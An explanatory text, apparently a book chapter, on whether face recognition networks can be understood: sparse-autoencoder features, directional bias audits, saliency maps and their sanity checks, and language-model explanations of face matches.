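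Beisbart also cites the philosopher Newman's suggestion that constructing software appropriately can avoid opacity in simulations. People who write their programs can do this, but training does not produce named parts unless somebody designs it to.

### Understanding the recipe

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, propose looking for understanding in a network's architecture, learning rule, loss and training data instead of its parameters. They observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand those lines in an ordinary course. After training, researchers have every weight and can measure any activity inside the network, yet Lillicrap and Kording know of nobody who feels they grasp how the processing works. Their main interest was neuroscience, and they similarly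 conclude that researchers should study how brains learn.

The recipe for ArcFace fits on a page. Someone who understands it can explain why photographs of one person end up close together, and can sensibly guess what a smaller margin would do. Lillicrap and Kording argue that this kind of knowledge is much more useful than the weights to anyone who wants to change a system.

The recipe is less useful to a traveller whom the gate has just rejected. It is the same for every photograph, so it cannot explain why this traveller's pair scored below the threshold. Two networks trained with the same recipe from different random starting values could still score a borderline pair on opposite sides of the threshold.

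The recipe also includes the data, which would take months to look through. At one second per photograph, ArcFace's 5.8 million would take 67 days, and WebFace42M's 42 million would take 486. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a person who went through every image in a training set would not meaningfully understand the whole. Unlike a parameter, though, a photograph makes sense by itself. An auditor can take a sample of photographs and count how many show people over 70, but no comparable count exists for parameters.

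Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a short description of such networks exists. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. People have spent a long time trying to write a similar set of rules for Go, without success. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that recognising images is closer to Go, because most of what a working network contains comes from a world full of arbitrary detail.

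A gas is a more hopeful comparison, since its temperature and pressure summarise it without describing any single atom. Lillicrap and Kording argue that this works because the atoms are all alike, while each cell in a brain may be unique. The units of a face network also differ from one another, and swapping two of them leaves the network's output unchanged only if their weights are swapped too.

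Their scepticism is a conjecture, and they say a useful intermediate language for describing trained networks may yet be found. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a growing collection of results on the inner workings of the networks behind chatbots, but little agreement on an overall framework.

### Experiments with models people can read

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether reducing a model to a few numbers with plain names helps the people who use it. They recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance.

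People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Some people had a model that used only two of these facts, and others had one that used all eight. The two-fact model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some people in each group saw the amounts their model used, and the rest saw only its prediction. On ordinary apartments the two models gave the same rounded price, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

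In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. A separate group worked without a model.

Of the four groups in the experiment, people who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing their model's predictions, while those who saw the workings of the eight-feature model were the worst, behind even those who saw no workings. Eight features were apparently too many for people to use, although the experiment did not test whether working memory was the reason.

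People who saw a simple model reported slightly more confidence in it, but their estimates differed from its predictions about as much as those of people with the hidden eight-feature model. For ordinary apartments, people's adjusted estimates were less accurate on average than the model's predictions.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested whether people would catch a mistake. They invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $700,000 to its price for the two extra bathrooms. People who could see how the model worked corrected this price less than people who could not. In a less extreme case, a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups moved about equally far from the model's price.

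A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people wrote their own estimates for all the apartments before using the model. Those who saw its workings then corrected its estimates for the unusual apartments about as well as the others did.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested the researchers' suggestion that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. Half of the participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who weren't warned, those who saw the model's workings again corrected it less. The researchers found no significant difference among those who were warned, which fits their suggestion.

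Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues caution that they studied only one kind of model and one task, with members of the public as participants. Pricing an apartment is also very different from comparing faces. But the experiments are evidence against the assumption that a readable model automatically makes its users better at spotting errors.

They also contain an example of someone reading a model's parameters successfully. The researchers looked at the model's amounts, noticed that $350,000 per bathroom would lead to bad predictions when bathrooms outnumbered bedrooms, and invented an apartment to match. They had time, they were looking for faults, and the number was labeled. An auditor with a printout of IResNet101 could also have time and look for faults, but the numbers would have no such labels.

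### Size or missing structure?

Lillicrap and Kording cite compression research in which networks for ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, could not readily be shrunk below about 100,000 free parameters. At one per second, a person could read that many in about 28 hours, but they stress that these compressed networks are still not understandable in any meaningful sense.

Some very large networks, however, have simple descriptions. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) includes a simulated network of 5,000 units, with room for 25 million connections. The connections follow such a regular pattern that the activity of all 5,000 units stays within six dimensions, and a standard method can recover those dimensions from the activity alone. The network is linear, with none of the steps that turn negative sums into zero, so it is a far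 easier case than a face network.

The model is too large for a person to check its calculation by hand, but anyone with the file can use a computer to repeat the 24 billion operations in about 15 milliseconds and confirm the embedding. Explaining the result is difficult mostly because the reader lacks a description of the model in larger parts, each with a job that someone could name and test. Such a description would help more than any reduction in the number of parameters. Going from 65.15 million parameters to 1.77 million removes 97% of the reading but leaves the reader no better able to explain a match. Size still matters because it makes the search for those larger parts slower and more expensive.

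## What have researchers found inside these models?

The easiest place to look for larger parts is the end of the network, which has only 512 outputs, which researchers call units. If each unit responded to one feature, such as the width of the nose or a beard, an engineer could label all 512 and read an embedding much as Bledsoe's operators could read his 20 distances.

### Deleting most of the embedding

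Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, examined 512 units of a 101-layer face network, using about 22,300 photographs of 3,531 people from IJB-C. They picked a few units at random and measured how well they could tell people apart using only those units. They made 50 random selections for each number of units.

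Their measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random pair of photographs of the same person scores higher than a random pair of photographs of different people. Suppose three same-person pairs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two different-person pairs score 0.5 and 0.3. The same-person pair scores higher in five of the six possible comparisons, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

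| Units kept | AUC |
|---|---|
| 512 | about 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.72 |

An AUC of 0.80 would be useless at a passport gate, since two photos of different people would score higher than two photos of the same person a fifth of the time. AUC also combines all thresholds, so even a value close to 1 is little evidence of accuracy at the strict thresholds needed to search 12 million mugshots. Still, four units chosen blindly did far better than guessing.

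Any few units may be enough either because the units are near-copies of each other or because each holds a different clue to identity. Parde and colleagues ruled out near-copies by finding that 95% of the correlations between pairs of units were below 0.17 in size, where 1 would mean that two units always move together. The identity of the person in the photograph accounted for an average of 69% of the variation in a unit's output, and at least 65% for every unit. (Sorting the same photographs into 3,531 groups at random would account for about 16%.) Identity is therefore spread over the whole embedding, so nobody can attribute a match between two faces to a single unit.

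The same units contain information about gender and the angle of the head. Using all 512 units, a simple classifier got the gender right 91.1% of the time, and a similar method estimated the angle to within about 7 degrees. But gender accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in an average unit, and head angle for even less. With only 32 units, estimates of the angle were no better than chance.

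### Directions instead of units

Single units may not reveal much, because the axes can move without changing the angle between two embeddings. For example, the two-number embeddings (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine of 6/10. Replacing the numbers in each with their sum and their difference gives (4, 2) and (4, −2), whose cosine is 12/20, which is also 0.6.

ArcFace's loss depends only on angles, so it is the same whichever set of axes is used. An axis would therefore line up with a feature such as a beard only by coincidence. Parde and colleagues make the same argument about their own network and conclude that meaning lies in directions through the whole space.

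A direction combines units by multiplying each one's value by a fixed weight and adding the results. With weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the reading depends on both units, and it is 5 for the embedding (3, 4) and 0 for (4, −3).

Parde and colleagues used a standard statistical method, principal component analysis, to find the direction along which the embeddings vary most, then the next, and so on through all 512. Information about identity was mostly in the first 150 or so directions, gender mostly between the 150th and the 200th, and head angle mostly after that. These kinds of information are mixed together in every unit but partly separate along these directions. The separation is coarse, because each range contains dozens of directions and nobody has a name for any one of them.

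### What embeddings contain besides identity

Training photographs are labelled only with the person's identity. Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, point out that any arrangement that keeps different people far enough apart would satisfy the loss. In practice, photographs of men and of women end up in clearly separate regions in both ArcFace and the older FaceNet.

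Researchers tested 40 attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, on 1,965 celebrities. For each attribute, they took one photograph per person and compared the distances between embeddings of people who share the attribute with the distances between embeddings of people who differ in it. The two sets of distances differed for a large majority of the attributes, which indicates that those attributes affect the embeddings.

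These effects can be statistically clear but small. In one of the ArcFace networks, embeddings of different people were on average almost exactly at right angles. The attributes change these angles slightly, which may be enough to give some pairs of strangers higher similarity scores than others.

Leroy and colleagues also studied how far changing an attribute moves one person's embeddings. They trained several networks further on artificial faces in which only one attribute changed at a time, and the networks became less sensitive to that attribute. Engineers can therefore reduce the influence of an attribute such as glasses without knowing which parameters are responsible for it.

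A stored template can leak more than a person's sex. *SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, 2026) cites a growing body of work, including *Beyond Identity* (Terhörst and colleagues, 2020), that finds templates contain much more about a face than identity.

### Before the final layer

Diniz and Schwartz (2021), in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, looked for facial attributes in the hidden layers, which lie between the photograph and the embedding. They trained a 50-layer network to recognise people, then trained simple classifiers to predict 40 attributes from each layer's outputs. They also looked for the single output, or neuron, that best predicted each attribute. For comparison, they retrained the network to predict the attributes directly.

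| Attribute | Best single neuron (%) | Best whole layer (%) | Network retrained for attributes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 96.2 | 97.7 | 98.2 |
| Wearing a hat | 96.3 | 97.5 | 98.9 |
| Eyeglasses | 96.1 | 98.3 | 99.5 |
| Big nose | 68.7 | 72.6 | 83.9 |
| Wearing a necklace | 54.7 | 62.7 | 86.2 |
| Average of all 40 | 77.4 | 83.1 | 90.2 |

Diniz and Schwartz found a single neuron that predicts gender with 96% accuracy, while Parde and colleagues found gender spread thinly over the units. These findings may be compatible, because Diniz and Schwartz searched for the best neuron in layers with up to 800,000 outputs, whereas Parde and colleagues studied the 512 outputs at the end. In the last layers, even the eight best neurons did much worse than the whole layer for most attributes. Diniz and Schwartz suggest that the neurons there specialise in telling people apart, which spreads the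 attributes among them. The two studies used different networks, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

Blur, pale skin and the position of the mouth became harder to predict from later layers. This is desirable because they vary between photographs of the same person. Glasses and hats stayed easy to predict, which Diniz and Schwartz take to mean that the network uses them as cues, perhaps because the celebrities in its training set have favourite accessories. That may be right, but a classifier's success shows only that the information is present, not that it affects the score.

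Rot, Jutreša and colleagues use another method on early layers in *FaceMINT*, a free software library for inspecting face networks. A program starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it until a chosen part of the network responds as strongly as possible. Early layers typically produce edges and repeating patterns, and late ones produce something more like a face. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (Krug and Stober, 2025) searches individual layers for bias, but in general image-recognition networks.

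It is easy to read too much into pictures like these. Diniz and Schwartz found that some of the neurons that best detected glasses responded least when glasses were present, so an image that maximises such a neuron's response would suggest the opposite of what the neuron detects. They also cite earlier research in which people found meaningful patterns even along randomly chosen directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

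Gender, glasses and hats are attributes that researchers thought of in advance. A sparse autoencoder can find directions without such a list. It is a second network that takes embeddings as input and leaves the face network unchanged. For each embedding it does three things:

1. It encodes the embedding by multiplying it by learned weights, which gives a long list of activations, one for each feature in a dictionary.
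2. It keeps the strongest activations and sets the others to zero.
3. It rebuilds the embedding. Every feature has its own direction, a list of 512 numbers. The autoencoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results.

Training compares the rebuilt embedding with the original and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. (Some versions replace the second step with a penalty on activations or a learned cut-off.)

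Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the dictionary had three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The embedding (3, 4.1) is close to 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), so the autoencoder can describe the face with a single active feature of strength 5, leaving an error of 0.1 in the second number.

A person then looks at the photographs that activate the third feature most strongly. If nearly all of them show beards, "beard" is a reasonable name for it. To test the name, the person can add more of the feature's direction to an embedding and measure what changes.

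The dictionary has more features than the embedding has numbers because it is based on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network packs many features into a small space by giving them overlapping directions. This works as long as any one face needs only a few features.

### Long descriptions and short ones

Rot and colleagues built large dictionaries that reproduce embeddings almost exactly. SCOUT, Todorov and colleagues' method, uses a smaller dictionary and far fewer active features. The table compares the two methods on the same kind of network, an IResNet50 trained with AdaFace, a newer loss that adjusts the margin to image quality.

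| | FaceMINT | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 65,536 | 8,192 |
| Active features per face | 400 | 32 on average |
| Cosine between rebuilt and original embedding | 0.9998 | 0.7743 |
| Corresponding angle | about 1° | about 39° |

FaceMINT's description is faithful but barely shorter than the original. It replaces 512 numbers with 400, and a reader also needs to know which of the 65,536 features those 400 numbers belong to. SCOUT's 32 features are far easier to look through, but they are still many more than the three to five items Cowan thinks people can hold in mind.

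The reconstructed embedding is 39 degrees from the original, while ArcFace's training photographs end up around 30 degrees from their own person's centre. The squared error is about 40% of the embedding's average squared value. Todorov and colleagues report this error as 0.0008 and call it low, but the average squared value in a 512-number embedding of length 1 is only 1/512, or about 0.002. They accept the error because they want a dictionary of directions, not an exact copy, and their edits start from the original embedding.

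Rot and colleagues also trained autoencoders with different numbers of active features on two networks, AdaFace and a vision transformer called SwinFace. With no active features, the error was about 0.91 for both.

| Active features | Error, AdaFace | Error, SwinFace |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2189 | 0.1704 |
| 100 | 0.1485 | 0.0605 |
| 200 | 0.0961 | 0.0000 |
| 300 | 0.0304 | 0.0000 |
| 400 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |

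The first 50 features remove about three quarters of AdaFace's error, and removing the rest takes hundreds more. SwinFace needs only half as many features as AdaFace for a nearly exact copy, so the number of features needed to describe an embedding depends on the network as well as the method.

Explaining a score takes more terms than describing a face. The score is the product of two embeddings, so if each embedding is a sum of 32 features, the score has 32 × 32 = 1,024 terms. With 400 features each, it has 160,000. Most of these terms will be small because the directions in both dictionaries are nearly perpendicular to each other, but their sum may not be negligible.

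### Who names the features?

Rot and colleagues could not look at all 65,536 features, so they sampled 200 from each autoencoder, choosing features that respond to between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 of the 17 million photographs they used. For each feature, two examiners looked at up to 256 of the photographs that activated it most strongly, and they named the feature only if they agreed on the name. The names included "infants", "baseball caps", "older men, beards" and "caricatures, comics".

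Rot and colleagues then asked 89 people, mostly non-experts, what the photographs for each of 11 features had in common. About 98% gave an answer that matched "infants" and 96% gave one that matched "mouth obstructed", but only 25% matched "squinting", 19% "red cheeks" and 17% "large forehead". The respondents came from the researchers' own groups and social media circles.

Rot and colleagues acknowledge that relatively few features have an obvious meaning. Features that respond to more than a tenth of all photographs are among the hardest to name, and the examiners could see no pattern in most of these features. They help describe many faces, so they could matter more to matching than the baseball-cap feature does.

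A named feature can also partly track specific people. Of the 256 photographs that most strongly activated the "bindi" feature (a bindi is a mark worn on the forehead, mainly by Indian women), 92 showed the same person.

Rot and colleagues tested the features' names by editing photographs. When they removed baseball caps from 16 photographs, the average activation of the cap feature fell from 1.52 to zero. Removing bindis from 62 photographs reduced the bindi feature's activation from 1.73 to 0.39. These results are good evidence that the features respond to what their names describe.

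They also argue that the edits affected little else, since the number of active features typically fell by about one. This count is weak evidence, because it doesn't show whether other features changed in strength or replaced one another. The cosine similarity between the embeddings before and after removing a bindi was only 0.58 on average, so much more than one feature may have changed.

### From the word "bald" to a changed embedding

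SCOUT replaces the human examiners with CLIP, a separate network that scores how well an image fits a piece of text. To find a feature for baldness, Todorov and colleagues gave CLIP three phrases for baldness, such as "hairless head", and three for the opposite, such as "thick hair". They took the 1,024 photographs with the highest scores and the 1,024 with the lowest.

SCOUT then gives each feature a selectivity score, which is the share of bald photographs that activate it minus the share of other photographs that do. If a feature is active for 900 of the bald photographs and 10 of the others, its selectivity is 0.88 − 0.01 = 0.87. SCOUT takes the ten highest-scoring features and, for each one, finds the 10,000 people whose photographs activate it most strongly. It keeps the feature if CLIP rates at least 80% of those people as bald.

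The next step changes an embedding. If **x** is the original and **d** is the feature's direction, both of length 1, the new embedding is

(**x** + α**d**) / |**x** + α**d**|

where α sets the strength of the change, and the division brings the length back to 1. If **d** is at right angles to **x**, a strength of 0.4 leaves the new embedding with a cosine of 1/√1.16, or about 0.93, to the old one.

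A decoder, another network, turns the new embedding into a picture of a face, and CLIP scores the picture with a different set of phrases. At a strength of 0.4, the average baldness score of 100 faces, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by between 0.28 and 0.53, depending on the face network.

Todorov and colleagues also checked whether such changes stop the system from recognising people. For each feature in the dictionary, they changed one embedding in every LFW pair at a strength of 1. In the worst case, false non-matches rose from 0.23% to 0.73%, or about 15 more rejections among LFW's 3,000 same-person pairs.

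### What the names leave unexplained

The identity check is less demanding than it looks, because it used easy photographs and a threshold with a false match rate of one in 100, a thousand times looser than the strict setting in the earlier comparison of small networks. Most of the outcome can also be predicted from geometry. Suppose two photographs of one person have a cosine of 0.6, and the added direction is at right angles to both embeddings. At a strength of 1, the cosine falls to 0.6/√2, or 0.42. Rot and colleagues give 0.25 as a threshold for AdaFace, so the pair would still match regardless of what the direction meant.

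The check is useful to someone who wants to edit templates without spoiling them. But if adding baldness hardly affects whether two photographs match, baldness probably did little to decide the match. Good training should produce this result, since people lose their hair and remain the same people. It also means that the features with the clearest names may matter least for identifying someone.

Another SCOUT result fits this suspicion. On a set of celebrity photographs, SCOUT could raise the baldness score by 0.92 while the embedding still had a cosine similarity of 0.91 to the original. The largest rise in the "East Asian" score was 0.53, and the similarity fell to 0.76. Appearance linked to ancestry seems harder to separate from identity than hair.

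Another problem is that Todorov and colleagues use CLIP to choose the example photographs, approve the feature and score the result. They use different phrases for choosing and scoring, which guards against a lucky choice of words but not against mistakes that CLIP makes with any wording. If CLIP tended to confuse shaved heads with bald ones, the feature would confuse them too, and the test would not reveal it. The decoder could also add errors, though two differently built decoders gave changes in the same direction for four other concepts.

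The named features in FaceMINT and SCOUT also describe only the embedding, the network's final output. The autoencoder names some of the results of the network's calculation but doesn't show how the network reaches them. An engineer who finds a baldness feature in the embedding still doesn't know how the earlier layers distinguish a bald head from a swimming cap, or which of the tens of millions of parameters they use to do it.

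### Searching for bias along directions

Directions can be useful even when they don't explain any particular match. An audit usually sorts people into labelled groups and compares error rates, so it can miss a group that nobody has labelled. *Discovering Intersectional Bias via Directional Alignment in Face Recognition Embeddings* (Serna, 2025) describes LatentAlign, a method for finding such groups.

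Ordinary clustering programs, which group nearby embeddings, do badly here because they mostly find individuals, whose photographs training has already pulled into tight clusters. LatentAlign starts from a small set of similar embeddings and computes their average direction, giving each person equal weight however many photographs they have. It then adds the embedding closest to this direction, recomputes the average and repeats until no remaining embedding is close enough. As the group grows, features peculiar to each person average out, leaving those the group shares.

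In ArcFace embeddings, the method found groups such as blonde white women, older Indian men in turbans, and Chinese men with moustaches in black-and-white photographs. An ordinary breakdown by ethnicity and sex would not include the last group, partly because it depends on the photograph as well as the person. Across the networks and datasets Serna tested, false match rates within the discovered groups were up to four times those within groups defined by labels.

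Some of the excess in false matches comes from how LatentAlign picks the photographs. It selects those whose embeddings are close to a common direction, and such embeddings also tend to be close to each other. If two strangers' embeddings each have a cosine of 0.6 with the group's direction and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.36, which is above the AdaFace threshold of 0.25.

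The directions seem to correspond to traits people can recognize. Serna took directions from one set of photographs and applied them to embeddings from another. Moving the embeddings along the first group's direction made the decoded faces steadily more likely to look blonde, young, female and white, while their chance of wearing a hat stayed about the same. An auditor could use the groups to decide whom to test. For older men in turbans, for example, the auditor could collect new photographs, chosen without using the embeddings, and measure the false match rate on them.

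## Can a system explain why it matched two faces?

Sparse features can help label parts of an embedding, but a rejected traveller or a suspect wants to know why two particular photographs got the score they did. Researchers have tried to explain this with pictures, with sentences, and with networks whose score can be broken into parts. Any of these can look convincing, but faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation reflects what the model computed, is a harder problem.

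### Covering parts of a face

To test whether a network relies on the nose, someone can cover the nose and compare the photographs again. Knoche and Rigoll (2022), in *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification*, turned this idea into a program that later papers call xFace. It produces a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that, according to the method, influenced the result.

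xFace slides a black square across a photograph, five pixels at a time, and runs the network on every covered copy. Each time, it measures the distance between the two embeddings, which is 1 minus their cosine. Suppose the distance starts at 0.40. If it rises to 0.52 with the nose covered, the nose was making the faces more alike, and the program colours it green. If it falls to 0.37 with an eye covered, the eye was keeping them apart, and the program colours it red. xFace repeats this with squares of 7, 14 and 28 pixels and blends the results.

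The smallest square has 21 positions along each side of the photograph, the middle one 20 and the largest 17. That makes

21² + 20² + 17² = 1,130

covered copies of each photograph, and 2,260 runs of the network for the pair. Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, give the same total and timed it at 61 seconds on an ordinary processor, where the comparison itself takes about a tenth of a second. A minute is a small price in a disputed police match but far too long for a queue at a gate. xFace also needs only inputs and outputs, so an outsider can run it on a secret product, provided the product returns a score.

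Knoche and Rigoll checked the method on pairs of photographs in which they had copied a region, such as the eyes, from one onto the other, so they knew that region should match. In all three examples, the map marked the copied region as similar and the rest of the face as dissimilar, though less clearly when they had copied one eye and the mouth.

The maps also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the face. Knoche and Rigoll tried three ways of pairing up the covered copies, and two of them marked different regions in the two photographs of the same pair, which is hard to interpret. The size of the covering square changed the map a great deal, and its colour changed it too. In one correct match, covering the eyes and mouth brought the embeddings closer together. Nobody can tell from the map whether those eyes and that mouth were unhelpful to the network or whether the black squares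 themselves caused the change.

Even a correct map shows only where the similarity is. CorrRISE, a related method from *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (2023), covers random parts of the face and measures how the score correlates with which parts are covered. For one false match, it highlighted the nose and mouth. An investigator would learn that the network rated these regions as similar, but not whether that was because of their shape, the lighting or the blur.

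### Changing pixels instead of covering them

Zhang and Günther (2026) point out in *FAME* that a black square adds sharp edges that a network may respond to, while blurring a region may leave enough information for the network to use. Their method, also called FAME, uses the network's gradients to choose what to change. It uses the same calculus as training, but keeps the parameters fixed and finds which slight change to each pixel would reduce the similarity score. It changes the whole photograph in that direction, by at most one brightness level in 255 for any pixel, and repeats this 500 times. The pixels whose final values differ most from the originals form the map, after some blurring to join separate dots.

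The method needs white-box access, because the gradients depend on the parameters. Zhang and Günther adapted it from a technique for fooling networks with doctored images.

They also used it to test Grad-CAM, an older and very popular method. Grad-CAM rates each of the 49 cells in a face network's final 7 × 7 grid and stretches the grid over the photograph, assuming that each cell depends on the pixels beneath it. Zhang and Günther looked for the pixels that affected each cell. In a shallower network, the cells did depend on fairly fixed local areas. In IResNet50 and IResNet101, cells at the top of the grid depended on pixels in the middle of the face. A Grad-CAM map that highlights the forehead could therefore reflect the network's use of pixels around the nose.

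FAME can also map what made two faces look different, but Zhang and Günther give this map little importance. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) includes such a map in its definition of a good explanation for a rejected pair. Zhang and Günther doubt that it is always possible to identify what made two faces look different, since it is difficult to say which regions of two strangers' faces should differ most.

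### Deleting and inserting pixels

If a map ranks pixels correctly, removing the highest-ranked ones should cause the most errors. In the deletion test, Zhang and Günther removed the top 10% of pixels from one photograph in each pair, then the top 20%, and so on, and measured how many pairs the system still judged correctly at its original threshold. The insertion test starts with an empty picture and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. Each test's score is the average height of the accuracy curve it produces. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

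The table gives their results for IResNet101 on pairs of one frontal and one profile photograph. FGGB is another method that traces gradients back to the pixels. The second version of Grad-CAM rates each cell separately.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 74.91 | 85.21 |
| Grad-CAM, cell by cell | 59.26 | 94.36 |
| FGGB | 58.66 | 90.85 |
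| CorrRISE | 56.31 | 96.07 |
| FAME | 55.82 | 96.24 |

FAME comes first on both tests, but it leads CorrRISE by only half a point on one and less than a fifth of a point on the other. On surveillance photographs taken from the greatest distance, CorrRISE did better than FAME on deletion. Ordinary Grad-CAM clearly does badly on faces.

Ozturk and colleagues ran a version of the tests that tracks the similarity score instead of the number of correct decisions. As a baseline, they ranked pixels at random, which scored 0.658 on both tests with pairs from LFW. xFace did better than random on both, scoring 0.282 on deletion and 0.787 on insertion, so its maps are informative. A faster method called xSSAB, from *Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation* (2023), takes half a second. It scored 0.481 on deletion, but its 0.660 on insertion was no better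 than random.

These tests have a weakness too, because a half-erased face is unlike anything in the training photographs. The score may fall because the picture is strange, regardless of what the erased pixels contained. The tests may also favour xFace and CorrRISE, which build their maps by covering parts of the picture, much as the tests do.

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a simpler test. They took networks trained on general images and replaced the parameters with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back. A network with random parameters recognises nothing, so a map that explains recognition should change completely.

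Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a well-known method, hardly changed, while plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. With two other methods, people could still make out the bird from the original photograph after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of the network, so someone judging by eye would have accepted the map. But pixels that had counted for the answer now counted against it about half the time, and the map's correlation with the original fell to around zero.

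In a second test, they trained new networks on images whose labels had been shuffled. The networks could only memorise these labels, and they did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation's maps of a handwritten zero still marked most of the digit as relevant.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods with an edge detector, a simple program that marks places where brightness changes sharply. It uses no training and no neural network, yet its pictures look strikingly like some saliency maps. People find these pictures persuasive because the edges in a photograph tend to follow the object. They are probably more misleading for faces, where the strongest edges run around the eyes, nose and mouth, the features viewers expect to identify a person.

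Passing the test rules out only this one failure. Grad-CAM passed, but Zhang and Günther found that it puts the evidence in the wrong place on deep face networks. *When, Where, and Why* (2026) applied the test to explanations from a model that analyses videos of faces. Agreement with the original explanations fell from 1 to below 0, which is a clear pass, but those explanations placed only about 1.23 times as much weight on the face as an even spread over the picture would have. Zhang and Günther cite Adebayo and colleagues, but they base their main results for faces on deletion and insertion.

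### Sentences written to fit the answer

Most people would rather read a sentence than a coloured map. In *VerLM*, Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues (2026) trained a system to compare two photographs and write a paragraph about the result. Extra layers convert the photographs' embeddings into a form that GPT-2, a small language model, can process alongside words. GPT-2 then writes the paragraph, including the verdict. The language model therefore replaces the comparator and the threshold rather than explaining them.

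The example texts for training came from Llama, a larger language model that can process images. Hannan and colleagues had it describe each face separately. For each of 79,771 pairs, they then gave it the two descriptions, told it whether the faces belonged to the same person, and asked it to explain the answer by describing the similarities and differences. People checked the texts afterwards. But Llama had no access to a face network's calculation. It wrote justifications for answers it had been given, and VerLM learned to write in the same way.

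Hannan and colleagues scored VerLM by how closely its paragraphs resembled Llama's. BLEU and METEOR, two measures from machine translation, compare the wording, and BERTScore uses another language model to compare the meaning. On the shorter texts, VerLM scored 0.156 on BLEU, 0.399 on METEOR and 0.904 on BERTScore, while a simpler design scored 0.105, 0.334 and 0.888. If Llama had wrongly described someone as having green eyes, VerLM would have scored higher for repeating the mistake.

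One of VerLM's paragraphs describes both people as having dark brown hair and a defined jawline. It then concludes that they are different people, partly because of discrepancies in hair colour and facial structure. Hannan and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the texts are faithful and whether they help anyone.

A second approach keeps the face network and uses a general-purpose language model to describe its decision. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) did this for AdaFace with GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok-4, and changed the wording of the prompt when AdaFace had reported a non-match. GPT-4o produced sensible descriptions of eyebrows, wrinkles and jawlines, and in some cases corrected AdaFace's errors. These corrections may be useful as a second opinion, but they also suggest that GPT-4o was describing the photographs rather than AdaFace's decision, because a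 faithful account of a wrong decision would have explained the error without changing the decision.

### Letting the language model decide

The remaining option is to have the model that writes the explanation also make the decision. In *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026) gave 200,000 pairs of LFW photographs to four vision-language models, which take in both images and text. Each model returned a similarity score from 0 to 1 and a short justification. The researchers then passed the answers of two models to a third, which gave a final score. They tried all twelve combinations with four sets of information.

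The table shows the lowest equal error rate for each set. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. The best single model, Gemma, had a rate of 1.30%.

| What the third model received | Best equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Scores | 1.17% |
| Scores and justifications | 1.22% |
| Photographs and scores | 1.08% |
| Photographs, scores and justifications | 1.06% |

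The justifications made almost no difference to accuracy. When the photographs were available, adding the justifications improved accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, or about 20 pairs in 100,000. Without the photographs, the best result was slightly worse when the justifications were included.

Estrada-Real and colleagues also report that these models beat dedicated face networks, whose equal error rates on the same pairs were between 5.6% and 5.8%. Those error rates look too high, because Ozturk and colleagues report that AdaFace is 99.80% accurate on LFW's standard pairs. In the fusion experiment, AdaFace rejected 6.05% of same-person pairs at a false match rate of one in 1,000 and 6.13% at one in 10,000, so the stricter threshold made little difference. About 6% of the same-person pairs must have scored like pairs of different people, which could happen if the software had cropped the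 wrong face from photographs showing several people. Even so, AdaFace did far better than the language models at the stricter setting, where Gemma rejected 21.38% of same-person pairs and the best combination in the last row of the table rejected 30.52%. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, likewise found that such models lag behind specialised ones where high precision matters.

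To judge the explanations, Estrada-Real and colleagues read a small number of difficult cases, checking, for example, whether the explanations gave specific details or invented features. Gemma gave one pair of photographs of different people a score of 0.92. Its explanation described the eyes, the bridge of the nose and the mouth as nearly identical and suggested that the photographs showed the same person. The researchers found the explanation specific, coherent and grounded in the images, even though the match was false.

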